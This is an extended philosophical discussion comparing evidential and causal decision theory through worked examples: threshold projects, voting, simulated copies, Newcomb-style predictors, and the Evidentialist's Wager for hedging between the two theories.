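She might still conclude that decisions shared by many people deserve more thought. But if thinking for another hour is evidence that thousands of others do the same, she has to count their hours too. It would be better for one person to study helmets and publish the answer, and ordinary causal reasoning is enough to justify that.

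### When the aims conflict

The formula 2(1 + *rN*) depends on four assumptions: the agents have the same options with the same effects, the effects add up, nobody acts on a prediction of what the agents will do, and the agents want the same things. If all four hold and *r* isn't negative, an agent following EDT can make the same choice as one following CDT, without estimating *r*.

Causal impact and acausal influence can favor different acts when one of these assumptions fails. In the distant-town case, the conflict comes from the predictor. When agents have different values, an agent must also decide how to trade one set of values against another. Even without predictors or differences in values, the two can conflict because the agents' contributions interact or because the same act has different effects in different places.

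### Projects that need many contributors

Suppose each of 1,000 agents has one unit of good, which it can keep for the people nearby or contribute to a joint project. The project produces 5,000 units if at least 900 agents contribute and nothing otherwise. The total is 1,000 units if everyone keeps their unit and 5,000 if everyone contributes.

A single contribution makes a causal difference only if exactly 899 others contribute. Suppose the agent gives this a probability of 0.0001. Suppose also that contributing is evidence about what the others do, and that this evidence raises the probability that the project succeeds from 0.1 to 0.6 and the expected number of other contributors by 500.

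| Effect of contributing on expected value | CDT | EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Project | +0.5 | +2,500 |
| The agent's own unit | −1 | −1 |
| Other agents' units | 0 | −500 |
| Total | −0.5 | +1,999 |

The agent should contribute under EDT and keep its unit under CDT. Counting the 500 units that other agents give up doesn't change the answer here, but it would if the project were less valuable. Suppose success produced only 800 units. An agent that ignored the others' costs would calculate a net gain of 400 − 1 = 399 from contributing. The correct figure is 400 − 500 − 1 = −101. A loss makes sense, since 1,000 agents would be giving up 1,000 units to produce 800.

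With these probabilities, contributing is worthwhile under EDT if the project is worth more than 1,002 units, and under CDT if it is worth more than 10,000. The theories give different answers only between those values. If the project is worth 5,000 units, the agent should be willing to contribute at most half a unit under CDT, and at most 2,500 divided by 501, or just under five units, under EDT.

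Correlation can also count against contributing. Suppose the agent expects about 300 contributors, and its own contribution would be evidence that 20 more will contribute. Even with them, the project will almost certainly fail, so contributing wastes 21 units instead of one.

Voting has a similar structure. Suppose a candidate's victory would be worth ten million hours of people's time, and voting takes an hour. In a close election, where a single vote has a one-in-a-million chance of being decisive, an impartial follower of CDT has reason to vote, because the expected benefit is ten hours. If the chance is one in a hundred million, voting has an expected loss of 0.9 hours under CDT. But suppose that a supporter's vote is evidence that 10,000 more supporters will turn out, and that the probability of victory is one percentage point higher given that vote. Under EDT, after subtracting the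 time that the other supporters and the voter spend voting, the vote is worth 100,000 − 10,000 − 1 = 89,999 hours.

This differs from the helmet case because votes are worth more together than they seem to be one at a time. The causal chances of 10,001 separate votes add up to a rise of only 0.01 percentage points in the probability of victory, a hundredth of the rise the supporter expects from the larger turnout.

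The case for voting disappears if people on both sides reason alike. The rival's supporters may share her values but disagree about which candidate would serve those values better. If her vote is evidence that 10,000 of the rival's supporters will vote too, the probability of victory hardly changes, and she should count a loss of about 20,001 hours.

### The altruist's dilemma

The philosopher Max Khan Hayward describes a similar problem among people who want to do as much good as possible in *Doing Our “Best”?*. A graduate named Henry asks an organization called Doing the Best We Can for advice. The organization agrees with him that certain political reforms would be extremely valuable. But the reforms would need many people's help and are unlikely to succeed, so it advises him to take a well-paid job and give to effective charities. Henry then realizes that many of his peers received the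 same advice. If they had all gone into politics instead, the reforms would have had a good chance.

The organization can't simply tell its followers to campaign, because they take its advice only when they can see that it is rational, and each can see that campaigning is pointless unless enough others do it.

Hayward compares this with the *Hi-Lo game*, in which two people choose between two options without communicating. If both choose option 1, the result is worth 20. If both choose option 2, it is worth 10, and if they choose differently, it is worth nothing. Someone who has no idea what the other will do might give each option a 50% chance. Option 1 is then worth 10 and option 2 is worth 5, so she correctly chooses option 1. But the same method doesn't work for Henry, because if each of his peers has a 50% chance of campaigning, about half of them will, and that isn't enough. In the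 threshold project, if 1,000 agents each contribute with a probability of 50%, there is practically no chance that 900 of them will contribute.

Hayward thinks Henry has two kinds of reason. "Team reasons" are reasons for each person to play her part in the best outcome the group can bring about, and act-utilitarian reasons are reasons to do whatever is best given what the others will probably do. Following team reasons does harm if too few others follow them. Hayward proposes building social and political norms that lead people to cooperate by default, so that both kinds of reason favor the same act.

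EDT can also lead the agent to the better outcome, but only if the two people's choices are really correlated. Suppose that in the Hi-Lo game the other person has a 60% chance of choosing option 1 if the agent does, and a 10% chance if it doesn't. Under EDT, option 1 is worth 0.6 × 20 = 12 and option 2 is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Now suppose the other person has a 10% chance of choosing option 1 whatever the agent does. Option 1 is then worth only 2 and option 2 is still worth 9, so EDT recommends option 2, as Doing the Best We Can does. Henry's peers studied at the same university and follow the same kind of argument, so his choice may well be evidence about theirs, though perhaps not strong enough evidence to make the reforms likely.

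CDT doesn't rule out the better outcome either. Suppose the 1,000 agents in the threshold project are exact copies that can choose at random. The group does best if each contributes with a probability of about 0.93, which gives an expected total of about 5,070. If an agent expects the others to follow this policy, its own contribution has a 1 in 5,000 chance of being decisive, so its causal value is exactly the one unit the agent gives up. CDT then gives the agent no reason to deviate from the policy. But if the agent expects the others to keep their units, CDT gives it no reason to contribute. Causal altruists can therefore get stuck in the worse of two stable patterns, and Hayward's norms would help in that situation.

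### Copies in short-lived simulations

Agents that reason alike can also have very different effects when they act. Suppose an agent on a real planet can produce 1,000,000 units of good by working on the long-run future. It has *K* copies in computer simulations of the planet. Each copy has the same experiences and reasons in the same way, but its simulation will end before any long-run work pays off. The original and the copies can each produce 10 units of good by helping the people around them, and simulated people count as much as anyone else.

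Let *M* = *K* + 1 be the total number of agents. If they all work on the long-run future, only the original achieves anything, and the total is 1,000,000. If they all provide near-term help, the total is 10*M*. An agent that follows EDT therefore switches to near-term help when *M* is above 100,000.

A follower of CDT who knows about the copies switches at the same point. The agent can't tell which of the *M* it is, so it assigns a probability of 1/*M* to being the original. Long-run work then has an expected value of 1,000,000/*M*, and near-term help a value of 10. Both figures are the evidential ones divided by *M*, so their ratio is the same.

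An agent might be tempted both to discount long-run work because it is probably in a simulation and to multiply near-term help by the number of its copies. It would then compare 1,000,000/*M* with 10*M* and switch to near-term help when *M*² is above 100,000, which happens at about 316 agents.

| Agents (*M*) | EDT: long-run vs. near-term | CDT: long-run vs. near-term | Both adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
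| 100 | 1,000,000 vs. 1,000 | 10,000 vs. 10 | 10,000 vs. 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 vs. 10,000 | 1,000 vs. 10 | 1,000 vs. 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 1,000,000 vs. 1,000,000 | 10 vs. 10 | 10 vs. 1,000,000 |

The last column shows the mistake of comparing one agent's expected long-run impact with the near-term impact of all the agents together. With 1,000 agents, this mistake leads them all to help nearby, and they produce 10,000 units instead of 1,000,000. If they all choose long-run work, the original is certain to be among them, so an agent that counts the total shouldn't discount that work for the chance that it is a copy.

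*How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* (Tomasik 2016, Center on Long-Term Risk) applies this reasoning to altruists' priorities. Some altruists think the far future could contain so many minds that the short-term effects of our acts are negligible by comparison. Tomasik replies that advanced civilizations may run many short simulations of planets like ours. If we have copies in them, those copies repeat whatever we do to help in the short term, but their efforts to help in the long run mostly come to nothing because the simulations end too soon.

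With some simplifying assumptions, Tomasik estimates the ratio of long-run to short-term impact as

*L*/*S* = *T* × *D* / (*E*/*N* + *F*).

*E* is the amount of conscious experience on Earth in the near term, and *N* is the average amount that civilizations like ours eventually produce. *F* is the share of that future experience that consists of detailed simulations of planets about to colonize space. *T* is how much more it matters to influence a unit of future experience, and *D* is a discount for how much harder that experience is to influence. Tomasik suggests that *E*/*N* may be below 10⁻³⁰, and uses rough values of 10⁴ for *T* and 10⁻³ for *D*. If there are no simulations, *F* is zero and the ratio is at least 10³¹. If *F* is 10⁻⁶, the ratio falls to about 10⁷.

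The simulations therefore remove most of the far future's advantage but still leave it ahead by about ten million to one. Tomasik doesn't trust this number much, since the inputs are guesses and other plausible ones could make the ratio less than 1. The formula shows that a larger future can't raise the ratio without limit. Once *E*/*N* is much smaller than *F*, increasing *N* barely changes the ratio, because a larger future also contains more simulations.

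One objection is that we may have no simulated copies. In *Summary*, a short account of a paper by Teruji Thomas, Harris says that the argument that we live in a simulation is only as strong as our belief that simulated people greatly outnumber others. Tomasik answers that his argument needs only a modest probability that they do. Even a small chance that the copies exist matters, because short-term help does so much good if they do. If there is a 1% chance that *F* is about 10⁻⁶, the ratio rises roughly a hundredfold, to 10⁹, which is still far below 10³¹.

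Tomasik also calculates the ratio in two ways, using CDT with uncertainty about which copy one is and adding up the effects of all one's copies. Both methods give exactly the same result, so although the simulations may change what an altruist should do, they don't by themselves create a conflict between CDT and EDT.

### When the predictor runs a simulation

A follower of CDT might use the same idea to justify one-boxing. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem makes her prediction by simulating the agent, the agent can't be sure that it isn't the simulation. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives each possibility a probability of 0.5. If the agent is the simulation, one-boxing causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the box, and if it is the real agent, one-boxing costs $1,000. Under CDT, one-boxing is therefore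 better by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

When predictors are less accurate, we have to decide how to count the agents. In Cooper and colleagues' example, a predictor who is right 75% of the time tosses a coin, simulates the agent if it lands tails, and guesses at random if it lands heads. There is one agent after heads and two after tails, the real one and the simulation. This resembles the *Sleeping Beauty* problem, where a woman wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if tails, and doesn't remember the first awakening. "Halfers" say that when she wakes she should still give heads a probability of 1/2, while "thirders" say 1/3, because on average only a third of her awakenings follow heads.

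A thirder facing this predictor assigns probability 1/3 to being the simulation. One-boxing then beats two-boxing by 1/3 × $1,000,000 − 2/3 × $1,000, or about $332,667. Under EDT it wins by $750,000 − $251,000 = $499,000, which is exactly the thirder's figure times 1.5, the expected number of agents. A halfer assigns probability 1/4 to being the simulation, so her margin for one-boxing is $249,250. She also takes one box, but her margin isn't the EDT margin divided by the expected number of agents, so in other cases she could choose differently from EDT.

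The distant-town case works the same way. Suppose the predictor simulates the agent with probability 0.98 and otherwise guesses at random, which makes her right 99% of the time. There are then 1.98 agents on average. A thirder who follows CDT finds that declining leads by (0.98 × 10 − 1)/1.98, or about 4.4 lives, which is the evidential lead of 8.8 divided by 1.98. Such an agent declines because it might be the simulation, in which case declining causes the doses to go to the town. This reasoning only works if the agent cares about the town even when it is a simulation, as an impartial agent does.

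Cooper and colleagues ask whether this approach still works when other agents only partly resemble the chooser and nobody literally runs a simulation. They find that some beliefs about which agent one is let CDT endorse the policy with the best expected results, judged from the outset, if the other agents' probabilities of acting vary smoothly with the agent's own and each agent randomizes independently each time it acts. Without these conditions, CDT may reject that policy whatever the agent reasonably believes about which agent it is.

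Even where the approach works, it shows only that CDT permits the best policy. In one variation on the twins' dilemma, CDT permits three policies: defecting, cooperating with probability of about 0.88, and cooperating with probability of about 0.36. The second is the best available policy and the third is the worst. EDT compares whole policies by their expected results, so it chooses the best one.

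### Counting the copies once

Double counting is harder to notice when an agent doesn't know how many copies it has. Suppose the agent in the simulation case has a 99% chance of being alone and a 1% chance of having 999,999 simulated copies. It has to decide whether to keep these probabilities or, like a thirder, give more weight to the possibility with more agents. Thirding raises the probability that the copies exist from 1% to about 99.99%.

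| Theory and beliefs | Long-run work | Near-term help | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT, original probabilities | 1,000,000 | 100,010 | Long-run, by 10 to 1 |
| CDT, thirding | 100 | 10 | Long-run, by 10 to 1 |
| EDT, thirding | 1,000,000 | 9,999,010 | Near-term, by 10 to 1 |
| CDT, original probabilities | 990,000 | 10 | Long-run, by 99,000 to 1 |

In the first two rows, the agent takes the number of copies into account once. An EDT agent adds up what all the copies achieve, and a CDT agent adjusts the probabilities. In the third row the agent does both, and in the fourth it does neither. The literature on such problems usually pairs the theories with beliefs as in the first two rows. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) studies one solution that combines EDT with a generalized form of halfing. It also studies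 one that uses generalized thirding, which Cooper and colleagues combine with CDT.

An ordinary observation can cause the same mistake even when the number of agents is fixed. Suppose 1,000 identical agents in separate towns are each deciding whether to add a compound to the water. In each town, the compound will save one person if it is safe and kill 500 if it isn't. There is a 50% chance that it is safe. Each agent runs its own test, which is wrong 1% of the time, and one of them gets the result "safe".

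For its own town, the agent should expect 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 500 = −4.01 lives from adding the compound, so it shouldn't. But it may also reason that all the agents with the same result will make the same choice. There are 990 of them if the compound is safe and 10 if it isn't. If the agent keeps its updated probability of 99%, it calculates

0.99 × 990 × 1 − 0.01 × 10 × 500 = 930.1,

and adds the compound. It has now used the test result twice, once to raise the probability that the compound is safe and again to count more agents in the case where it is. Using the original 50% gives

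0.5 × 990 × 1 − 0.5 × 10 × 500 = −2,005.

This agrees with the figure for one town, since on average 500 agents get the result "safe" and 500 × −4.01 = −2,005.

Pairing EDT with halfing isn't a complete safeguard. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer, 2017) presents a variant of Sleeping Beauty in which a follower of EDT, whether a halfer or a thirder, accepts each of a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. An impartial agent should therefore check any such rule against the total that each policy would produce across all the agents, using the probabilities it had before it learned anything from its own position.

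## How to choose when unsure which decision theory is right

The calculations so far assume that the agent knows which decision theory to follow, but many people who have read the arguments don't. Suppose the agent in the distant-town case finds CDT more convincing but can't rule out EDT. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, the agent should take the dose if CDT is correct and decline it if EDT is. It has to choose before anyone settles the debate.

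The agent could follow whichever theory it finds more likely. But it would treat a 51% credence in CDT like a 99% credence, and it would ignore the stakes, which are one life under CDT and 8.8 under EDT. *Hedging* means weighting each theory's verdict by one's credence in the theory and by the stakes under it.

### The Evidentialist's Wager

MacAskill and colleagues argue that an altruist who hedges should usually side with EDT, even if she thinks CDT is much more likely to be correct. Their argument, the Evidentialist's Wager, has three premises.

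The first is that nobody should be nearly certain of CDT, because the PhilPapers survey showed that well-informed people disagree about it. This disagreement makes a one-in-a-million credence in EDT hard to defend, though a headcount doesn't determine what the credence should be. The argument also covers other theories that conflict with CDT. If the predictor models the agent's reasoning, the agent should also decline under FDT, so it can add its credence in FDT to its credence in EDT.

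The second premise is that correlated agents raise the stakes under EDT but not under CDT. The higher stakes don't change which act is better under EDT, but they matter here because the agent is weighing EDT's margin against CDT's, and only EDT's grows. If *N* other agents have their own towns and predictors, and the agent's choice has a correlation strength of *r* with each of theirs, declining leads by 8.8 × (1 + *rN*) lives under EDT and still trails by one life under CDT.

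The third premise is that the agent should hedge. The simplest way is to choose the act with the highest *meta expected value* (MEV), which averages the two expected values using the agent's credences in the theories:

MEV(*A*) = P(EDT) · EEV(*A*) + P(CDT) · CEV(*A*).

If *q* is the agent's credence in EDT and the rest is in CDT, it should decline when

*q* × 8.8 × (1 + *rN*) > 1 − *q*.

| Credence in EDT (*q*) | *rN* must exceed | Other agents needed if *r* = 0.01 (approx.) |
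|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | no minimum above zero | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.023 | 3 |
| 0.05 | 1.16 | 116 |
| 0.01 | 10.25 | 1,025 |
| 0.001 | 112.5 | 11,250 |

An agent with no correlated counterparts should decline the dose if *q* is above about 0.102. At *q* = 0.1, it should narrowly take the dose, but almost any correlation would be enough to make it decline. At *q* = 0.01, it should decline only if it has a fair, though not astronomical, number of counterparts.

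### Whether to hedge at all

MacAskill and colleagues present several cases in which it seems inadequate to say that an agent should do what the correct decision theory recommends, whatever the agent's credences in the competing theories.

In *Almost Equal Amounts*, the transparent box in Newcomb's problem holds $980,000 instead of $1,000, and the predictor is right 99% of the time. Under EDT, both options are worth exactly $990,000. Under CDT, taking both boxes is better by $980,000. In *Empty Box*, the transparent box is empty, so both options are equally good under CDT, while one-boxing is better by $980,000 under EDT. Someone with some credence in each theory should surely take both boxes in the first case and one in the second, though neither theory alone favors both choices.

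These cases show that more than one theory can matter, but they don't show that the size of the stakes matters. A rule of choosing an option that is acceptable under every theory you take seriously, if there is one, would give the same answers without comparing any amounts.

Another pair of cases, adapted from an article MacAskill published in 2016, varies what is at stake under each theory. In the first, the transparent box contains a stick of gum, and the opaque box contains a million doses of a life-saving cure if the predictor foresaw one-boxing. One-boxing seems right, since under CDT it gives up only the gum. In the second, the transparent box contains a million doses, and the opaque box contains a million doses and the gum if the predictor foresaw one-boxing. Taking both boxes seems right here, since one-boxing gains only the gum under EDT but gives up a million doses under CDT.

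The two theories disagree in the second case only if the predictor is practically infallible. If she were right 99% of the time, EDT would also favor taking both boxes, by about 20,000 lives. So anyone who pictures a very good but fallible predictor may be agreeing with both theories rather than hedging between them.

Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, have another explanation for why the stakes affect our intuitions. They think people are drawn to one-boxing because they don't quite believe that their choice can't affect the box. They imagine the box on a stage at the far end of an auditorium, with somebody thumping around underneath and a predictor who moonlights as a magician. A million dollars is a lot to stake on an assurance that nothing will change. Suppose a convinced causalist assigns probability *c* to her choice determining what is in the box.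 One-boxing gains her $999,000 if it does and costs her $1,000 if it doesn't, so she should take one box if *c* is above one in a thousand, even though she has no doubts about causal decision theory.

The same suspicion would lead her to take one box in the first gum case and both in the second. To find out whether people really hedge between theories, researchers would have to ask them about cases where an effect is impossible, such as a town on a planet that no signal can reach. MacAskill and colleagues report that they and some coauthors ran a study in which people were more likely to one-box when the stakes were higher for EDT than for CDT. They describe the study in one sentence, without its design or numbers, so it can't rule out that this suspicion explains the result.

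The last argument is about paying for information. Suppose a book arrives by time machine from the year 10,000 and proves beyond doubt which decision theory is correct, though any trustworthy book would do. Reading it costs $5. If an agent should simply follow the correct theory, it should not buy the book. Whichever theory is correct, acting on it straight away, by declining the dose if it is EDT or taking the dose if it is CDT, is better than paying $5 first and then doing the same thing.

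But refusing to spend $5 when lives are at stake seems reckless, and hedging explains why. Without the book, an agent with no correlated counterparts and a 5% credence in EDT would take the dose. The book has a 5% chance of leading it to decline instead, for a gain of 8.8 lives, so the book is worth 0.44 lives to it in expectation.

This seems the best of the arguments, since it involves no puzzle about what the agent can affect. It still leaves two problems, which MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge. An agent that is unsure about EDT and CDT should presumably also be unsure whether and how to hedge. It should give some credence to *My Favourite Theory*, the view that an agent should follow the theory it finds most likely. To account for this uncertainty, it needs a third-order theory, about which it should also be unsure, and so on without end.

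The other problem is what "ought" means in the claim that an agent ought to hedge. Writers on moral uncertainty often say that the correct moral theory determines what we *morally* ought to do, while hedging is what we *rationally* ought to do. Decision theories are already theories of what we rationally ought to do, so this distinction can't explain why we ought to hedge between them. One could treat "evidential utilitarianism" and "causal utilitarianism" as two moral theories, but that won't help someone who is playing for money. MacAskill and colleagues conclude that whether one ought to hedge is an open question, and they defend only the claim that if one ought to, one should generally follow EDT.

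### Nozick's weights

Nozick had already noticed that stakes matter. In *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), he wrote that it would be "unreasonable to place absolute confidence in any one particular line of reasoning" about such cases. Schmidtz and Wright explain how changing the amounts in the boxes shows this. Someone absolutely confident in the two-boxer's argument would take both boxes even if the transparent one held only a dollar, while someone absolutely confident in the one-boxer's argument would leave the transparent box behind even if it held nearly a million.

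Most of us would switch from one-boxing to two-boxing at some intermediate amount in the transparent box. If that box holds $*K* and the predictor is right 99% of the time, one-boxing is better by 980,000 − *K* dollars under EDT and worse by *K* dollars under CDT. An agent that weights the two theories by its credence in each, with credence *q* in EDT, therefore takes one box as long as *K* is less than 980,000 × *q*. Someone who switches at $98,000 is acting as if her credence in EDT were 0.1.

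Nozick, though, thought that EDT and CDT both have normative force, and he took the weights to measure how much force each has rather than the agent's credence in each. An act's *decision value* is a weighted sum of its causal expected value, its evidential expected value, and its symbolic utility, which is the value it has because of what it stands for. Letting a patient die might stand for abandoning people in one's care, and an agent could count that against declining. Nozick thought that symbolic utility needn't shrink in proportion to probability, since an act with a one-tenth chance of reaching a goal may not symbolise that goal at all.

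On this view, neither theory is the whole truth, so the agent could learn only the right weights from the book from the future, not which theory is correct. An agent that is sure of the weights has no uncertainty to hedge against, so it doesn't need a higher-order theory or a second kind of "ought". The problems return if the agent is unsure of the weights, and Nozick's view gives no obvious way to find them.

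The disagreement does not change the Wager's condition for declining if Nozick's evidential weight replaces *q* and symbolic utility is set aside. Even if EDT has a weight of only 0.01, the agent should decline once *rN* is above 10.25. To avoid this conclusion, a causalist must say that evidential considerations have no force or that their force has an upper limit.

### Comparing lives under two theories

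An agent can hedge only if it can compare how much is at stake under each theory. For moral theories this is notoriously difficult. Suppose someone can push a man off a bridge to stop a trolley that would kill five people, and she is torn between a theory on which only the number of deaths matters and one that forbids using a person as a means. Neither theory specifies how many deaths would be as bad as breaking the prohibition.

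MacAskill and colleagues think the problem is much easier for decision theories, because EDT and CDT can share a value function. If the agent takes its values from an ethical theory, such as the view that every life counts equally, a life in the distant town has the same value under both decision theories.

An agent might have no such theory, only preferences. Decision theorists can often construct a value function from preferences with a *representation theorem*, which shows that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain conditions acts as if maximising expected value. But nobody's preferences can satisfy both the conditions for EDT and those for CDT. MacAskill and colleagues respond with a theorem by James Joyce, which covers preferences held under the supposition that some proposition is true. The supposition that the agent declines means different things in the two theories, but a trivial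 supposition, such as "either it declines or it doesn't", means the same in both. The agent's preferences under that trivial supposition are enough to fix one value function for EDT and CDT.

Using the same values might bias the comparison in favor of EDT. A similar problem arises for someone unsure whether to maximise total or average welfare, who might put the two views on one scale by assuming that they agree about a world with a single person. In a world of a billion people, giving everyone one more unit of welfare is then a billion times as valuable on the total view as on the average view, so the average view has almost no influence on the decision.

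MacAskill and colleagues reply that EDT doesn't always have the higher stakes on their scale. In their *Evil Twin* case, an agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and one with $10,000 for a good charity. The opaque box contains $20,000 for the charity if a 99% accurate predictor foresaw that the agent would take only the opaque box. One-boxing is better by $9,600 under EDT, and two-boxing is better by $10,000 under CDT. But the agent has a perfectly correlated twin who faces the same choice with half the money and gives it to an organization that undoes the charity's work. This halves EDT's margin to $4,800 and leaves CDT's unchanged.

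The reply shows that the scale isn't biased by design. MacAskill and colleagues also say that cases like this are rare, so in practice EDT's recommendation will usually prevail. The comparison still seems fair to an agent that counts lives. It would be odd to value the ten people in the town less if CDT is correct, since CDT doesn't determine what their lives are worth.

### How many correlated agents there are

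MacAskill and colleagues rely on the number of future people who may reason in ways similar to the agent, as they don't expect the agent to have many exact copies nearby. They cite Bostrom's estimates that Earth could sustain 10¹⁶ more lives of normal length, and that there could be 10³⁴ life years if life spreads beyond Earth, or 10⁵⁴ if it becomes mainly digital. With an *r* of 0.01, an agent with a 1% credence in EDT needs about 1,025 counterparts, which is about one in ten trillion of the people in Bostrom's lowest estimate.

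These totals are only a starting point, because *N* counts agents that face a similar problem, and most future people may never meet a predictor. For most of those who do, an *r* of 0.01 may also be far too high. MacAskill and colleagues accept that reasonable people will disagree about this. But they point out that even someone who rejects the Wager on these grounds has accepted the surprising claim that beliefs about people in the distant future are relevant to how to handle doubts about decision theory.

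It also matters what an *r* of 0.01 means. It could mean that the agent has a slight and largely independent tie to each of the others. In that case, about ten more of the 1,025 can be expected to decline if it declines than if it doesn't, and it can be fairly confident of roughly that number. Or it could mean a 1% chance that they all choose as it does and a 99% chance that its choice is no evidence of what any of them will do. The expected value is the same, but in the second case it all comes from the 1% chance.

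### Infinite worlds

Several leading cosmological theories imply that the universe is infinite and contains infinitely many exact copies of any agent. If so, an agent's choice is correlated with infinitely many others, and the total number of people saved is the same infinity whether each agent saves ten people or one. On that way of counting, EDT gives the agent no reason to decline.

MacAskill and colleagues use a principle called *Expected Catching Up* to avoid this. Take a series of larger and larger regions of space and time, all centred on the agent. If one act has a higher expected value than another in every region beyond a certain size, it is the better act. As the regions grow they take in more correlated agents, so EDT's stakes keep growing, while CDT's stay at one life. (This assumes that sufficiently large regions always contain more agents who tend to choose as the agent does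 than agents who tend to do the opposite.)

However small the agent's credence in EDT is, a large enough region makes declining the better choice. At a credence of one in a million, the region has to contain about 113,636 exact copies besides the agent. Some region will be large enough even if the two theories use different scales of value, as long as the exchange rate between them is finite.

MacAskill and colleagues describe a serious flaw in the principle. Suppose the universe were rearranged so that the people saved by agents who choose the opposite way were nearer than the people saved by agents who choose the same way. The same people would exist, each exactly as well off as before, but Expected Catching Up would now favor taking the dose. That conflicts with *Pareto*, the principle that two worlds are equally good if they contain the same people and each person is equally well off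 in both.

Amanda Askell showed in 2018 that keeping Pareto, together with some other plausible assumptions, makes many infinite worlds impossible to rank against each other. MacAskill and colleagues therefore conclude only that someone who wants to avoid widespread incomparability will probably accept a view on which the Wager works, which is a much weaker claim than the one they make about finite worlds. A causalist could also be suspicious of the argument in the infinite case, because it works at any credence in EDT above zero and so doesn't depend on whether EDT is plausible.

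### Small credences and large stakes

Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* criticises arguments that give a surprising claim a small but "nontrivial" probability, offer little new evidence for it, and rely on high stakes to reach their conclusion. The criticism also applies to the Wager, though the piece isn't about it. One problem is that we can nearly always name more claims of the same kind. Pascal argued that even a small chance of an infinite reward is a reason to believe in God, and critics answered that some other god might punish the believer.

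A perverse decision theory might recommend the act that is the *worst* news about correlated agents. If an agent gives this theory the same credence as EDT, the two cancel out, and the choice depends only on CDT. The agent therefore needs some reason to take EDT seriously but not the perverse theory.

EDT has had able defenders for decades, and even causalists acknowledge its track record in Newcomb's problem, whereas nobody defends the perverse theory. At a credence of 10% in EDT, the Wager requires hardly any correlated agents. Acting on a 10% chance that one is making a mistake nearly nine times as large isn't fanatical, since most people buy insurance against less likely losses.

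Pascal's argument also depends on an unlikely fact, but the Wager doesn't have to. Whichever decision theory is correct, the towns of agents who decline nearly always have their doses. The agent is unsure whether that fact should guide its choice. This may not reassure a causalist, who will say that an error in reasoning doesn't deserve more influence just because it involves larger numbers. This objection becomes harder to answer as *q* falls. If an agent thinks EDT has one chance in a million of being correct and declines only because it expects a billion counterparts, its choice depends almost entirely on two numbers that it has no good way of estimating.

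### Agents with opposed values

Agents that reason alike may want opposite things. Suppose that for some of the agent's counterparts the dose is a poison and a good outcome is one in which many people die. If the agent declines, that is evidence that these opponents decline too, and therefore that their predictors sent ten doses of poison to some other town. With *G* allies, *B* opponents and the same *r* for all of them, declining leads under EDT by

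8.8 × [1 + *r*(*G* − *B*)].

If allies and opponents are equally common, they cancel out, and the lead goes back to 8.8. The agent then needs a credence in EDT of about 0.102 to decline, as it would if it were alone. If opponents outnumber allies by more than 1/*r*, EDT favors taking the dose.

MacAskill and colleagues answer that an exact balance would be a striking coincidence. Among a vast number of agents, one group will almost certainly be larger, so EDT's stakes will be high in one direction or the other. They say the same about agents who share the agent's values but tend to choose the opposite way. If those agents are the majority, even someone certain of EDT should take both boxes in Moral Newcomb, and EDT still drives the decision.

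This answer is incomplete because the groups may be very unequal without the agent having any idea which is larger. If the agent thinks a surplus of a million allies is as likely as a surplus of a million opponents, the expected surplus is zero, and the correlated agents add nothing to the expected value. The Wager therefore requires a reason to expect more allies than opponents.

There are some reasons to expect more allies than opponents among the agent's counterparts. The agent is itself one example of a being that reasons as it does and has its values. Evolution probably leads most creatures to prefer happiness to suffering, even if they agree on little else. Values and ways of reasoning may also go together, so that those who reason most like the agent are more likely to want what it wants. None of these reasons is strong, but even a small majority of allies can matter when there are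 many counterparts. Suppose there are a million counterparts with an *r* of 0.01, and 50.5% of them are allies. The surplus of 10,000 allies raises EDT's stakes from 8.8 to about 889 lives, and a credence in EDT of just over 0.1% is then enough to favor the option EDT recommends.

Evidence about whether allies outnumber opponents may also weaken the link between the agent's choice and its opponents' choices. If the agent discovers that its allies are in the majority, an opponent who makes the same discovery learns that it is in the minority. The two then reason from different premises, so the agent's choice is weaker evidence of what the opponent will choose.

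### Paying the blackmailer

EDT's bad advice in XOR blackmail, where it recommends that a homeowner pay $1,000 in response to a letter although paying has no influence on whether she has termites, doesn't justify giving it no credence. CDT does about as badly in Ahmed's bet on the past, and if one bad verdict reduced a theory's credence to zero, every theory of choice might end up with none. The Wager also doesn't depend on EDT alone, because FDT, which recommends refusing to pay the blackmailer, can also favor declining the dose.

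But XOR blackmail is also a problem for hedging. When the letter arrives, paying is better by $999,000 under EDT and worse by $1,000 under CDT. A homeowner who hedges should therefore pay if her credence in EDT is above one in a thousand. Adding some credence in FDT hardly helps her, because paying is only about $1,000 worse under FDT too. So a homeowner who is 99% sure that paying is a mistake still pays, and people who hedge this way lose more on average than people who don't.

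Anyone who finds this unacceptable needs a credence in EDT below 0.1%, or a way of hedging that doesn't just multiply credences by stakes. Neither necessarily defeats the Wager in the distant-town case. A homeowner's credence in FDT counts against paying, but the agent's credence in FDT supports declining, provided that the predictor works by modelling how the agent thinks. The agent can therefore be almost certain that EDT is false and still have a *q* of 10% or more.

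### Deep uncertainty about acausal effects

The agent may not be able to estimate *rN*, even roughly. It doesn't know who its counterparts are, what they want, or what their versions of "declining" do to the people around them. Under EDT, its choice may be evidence about many events that it would not understand. It might be able to say only that *x*, the value of *rN* after subtracting opponents, lies between −1,000 and 3,000.

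Under EDT, declining is then somewhere between 8,791 lives worse and 26,409 lives better. With a 10% credence in EDT and 90% in CDT, the overall figure is between 880 lives worse and 2,640 lives better. CDT gives a clear answer and has nine times the credence, but the one life at stake under CDT is too little to settle whether declining is better or worse overall. Hedging therefore makes the whole decision uncertain because EDT's answer is uncertain.

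The agent could insist on a precise estimate of *x*, but the estimate would depend on the probabilities it gave to the values in the range. If it treated them all as equally likely, the average would be 1,000 and it should decline. But it has no reason to treat them as equally likely, and other probabilities could make the average negative.

The agent might instead follow CDT whenever EDT gives no guidance. This would let it save the patient in front of it, but it is a risky habit. The long-run causal effects of saving a life are also hard to foresee, so an agent that ignored every possibility it couldn't evaluate might ignore most of what matters. And if EDT is correct, taking the dose has the same unknown implications for distant agents whether or not the agent considers them.

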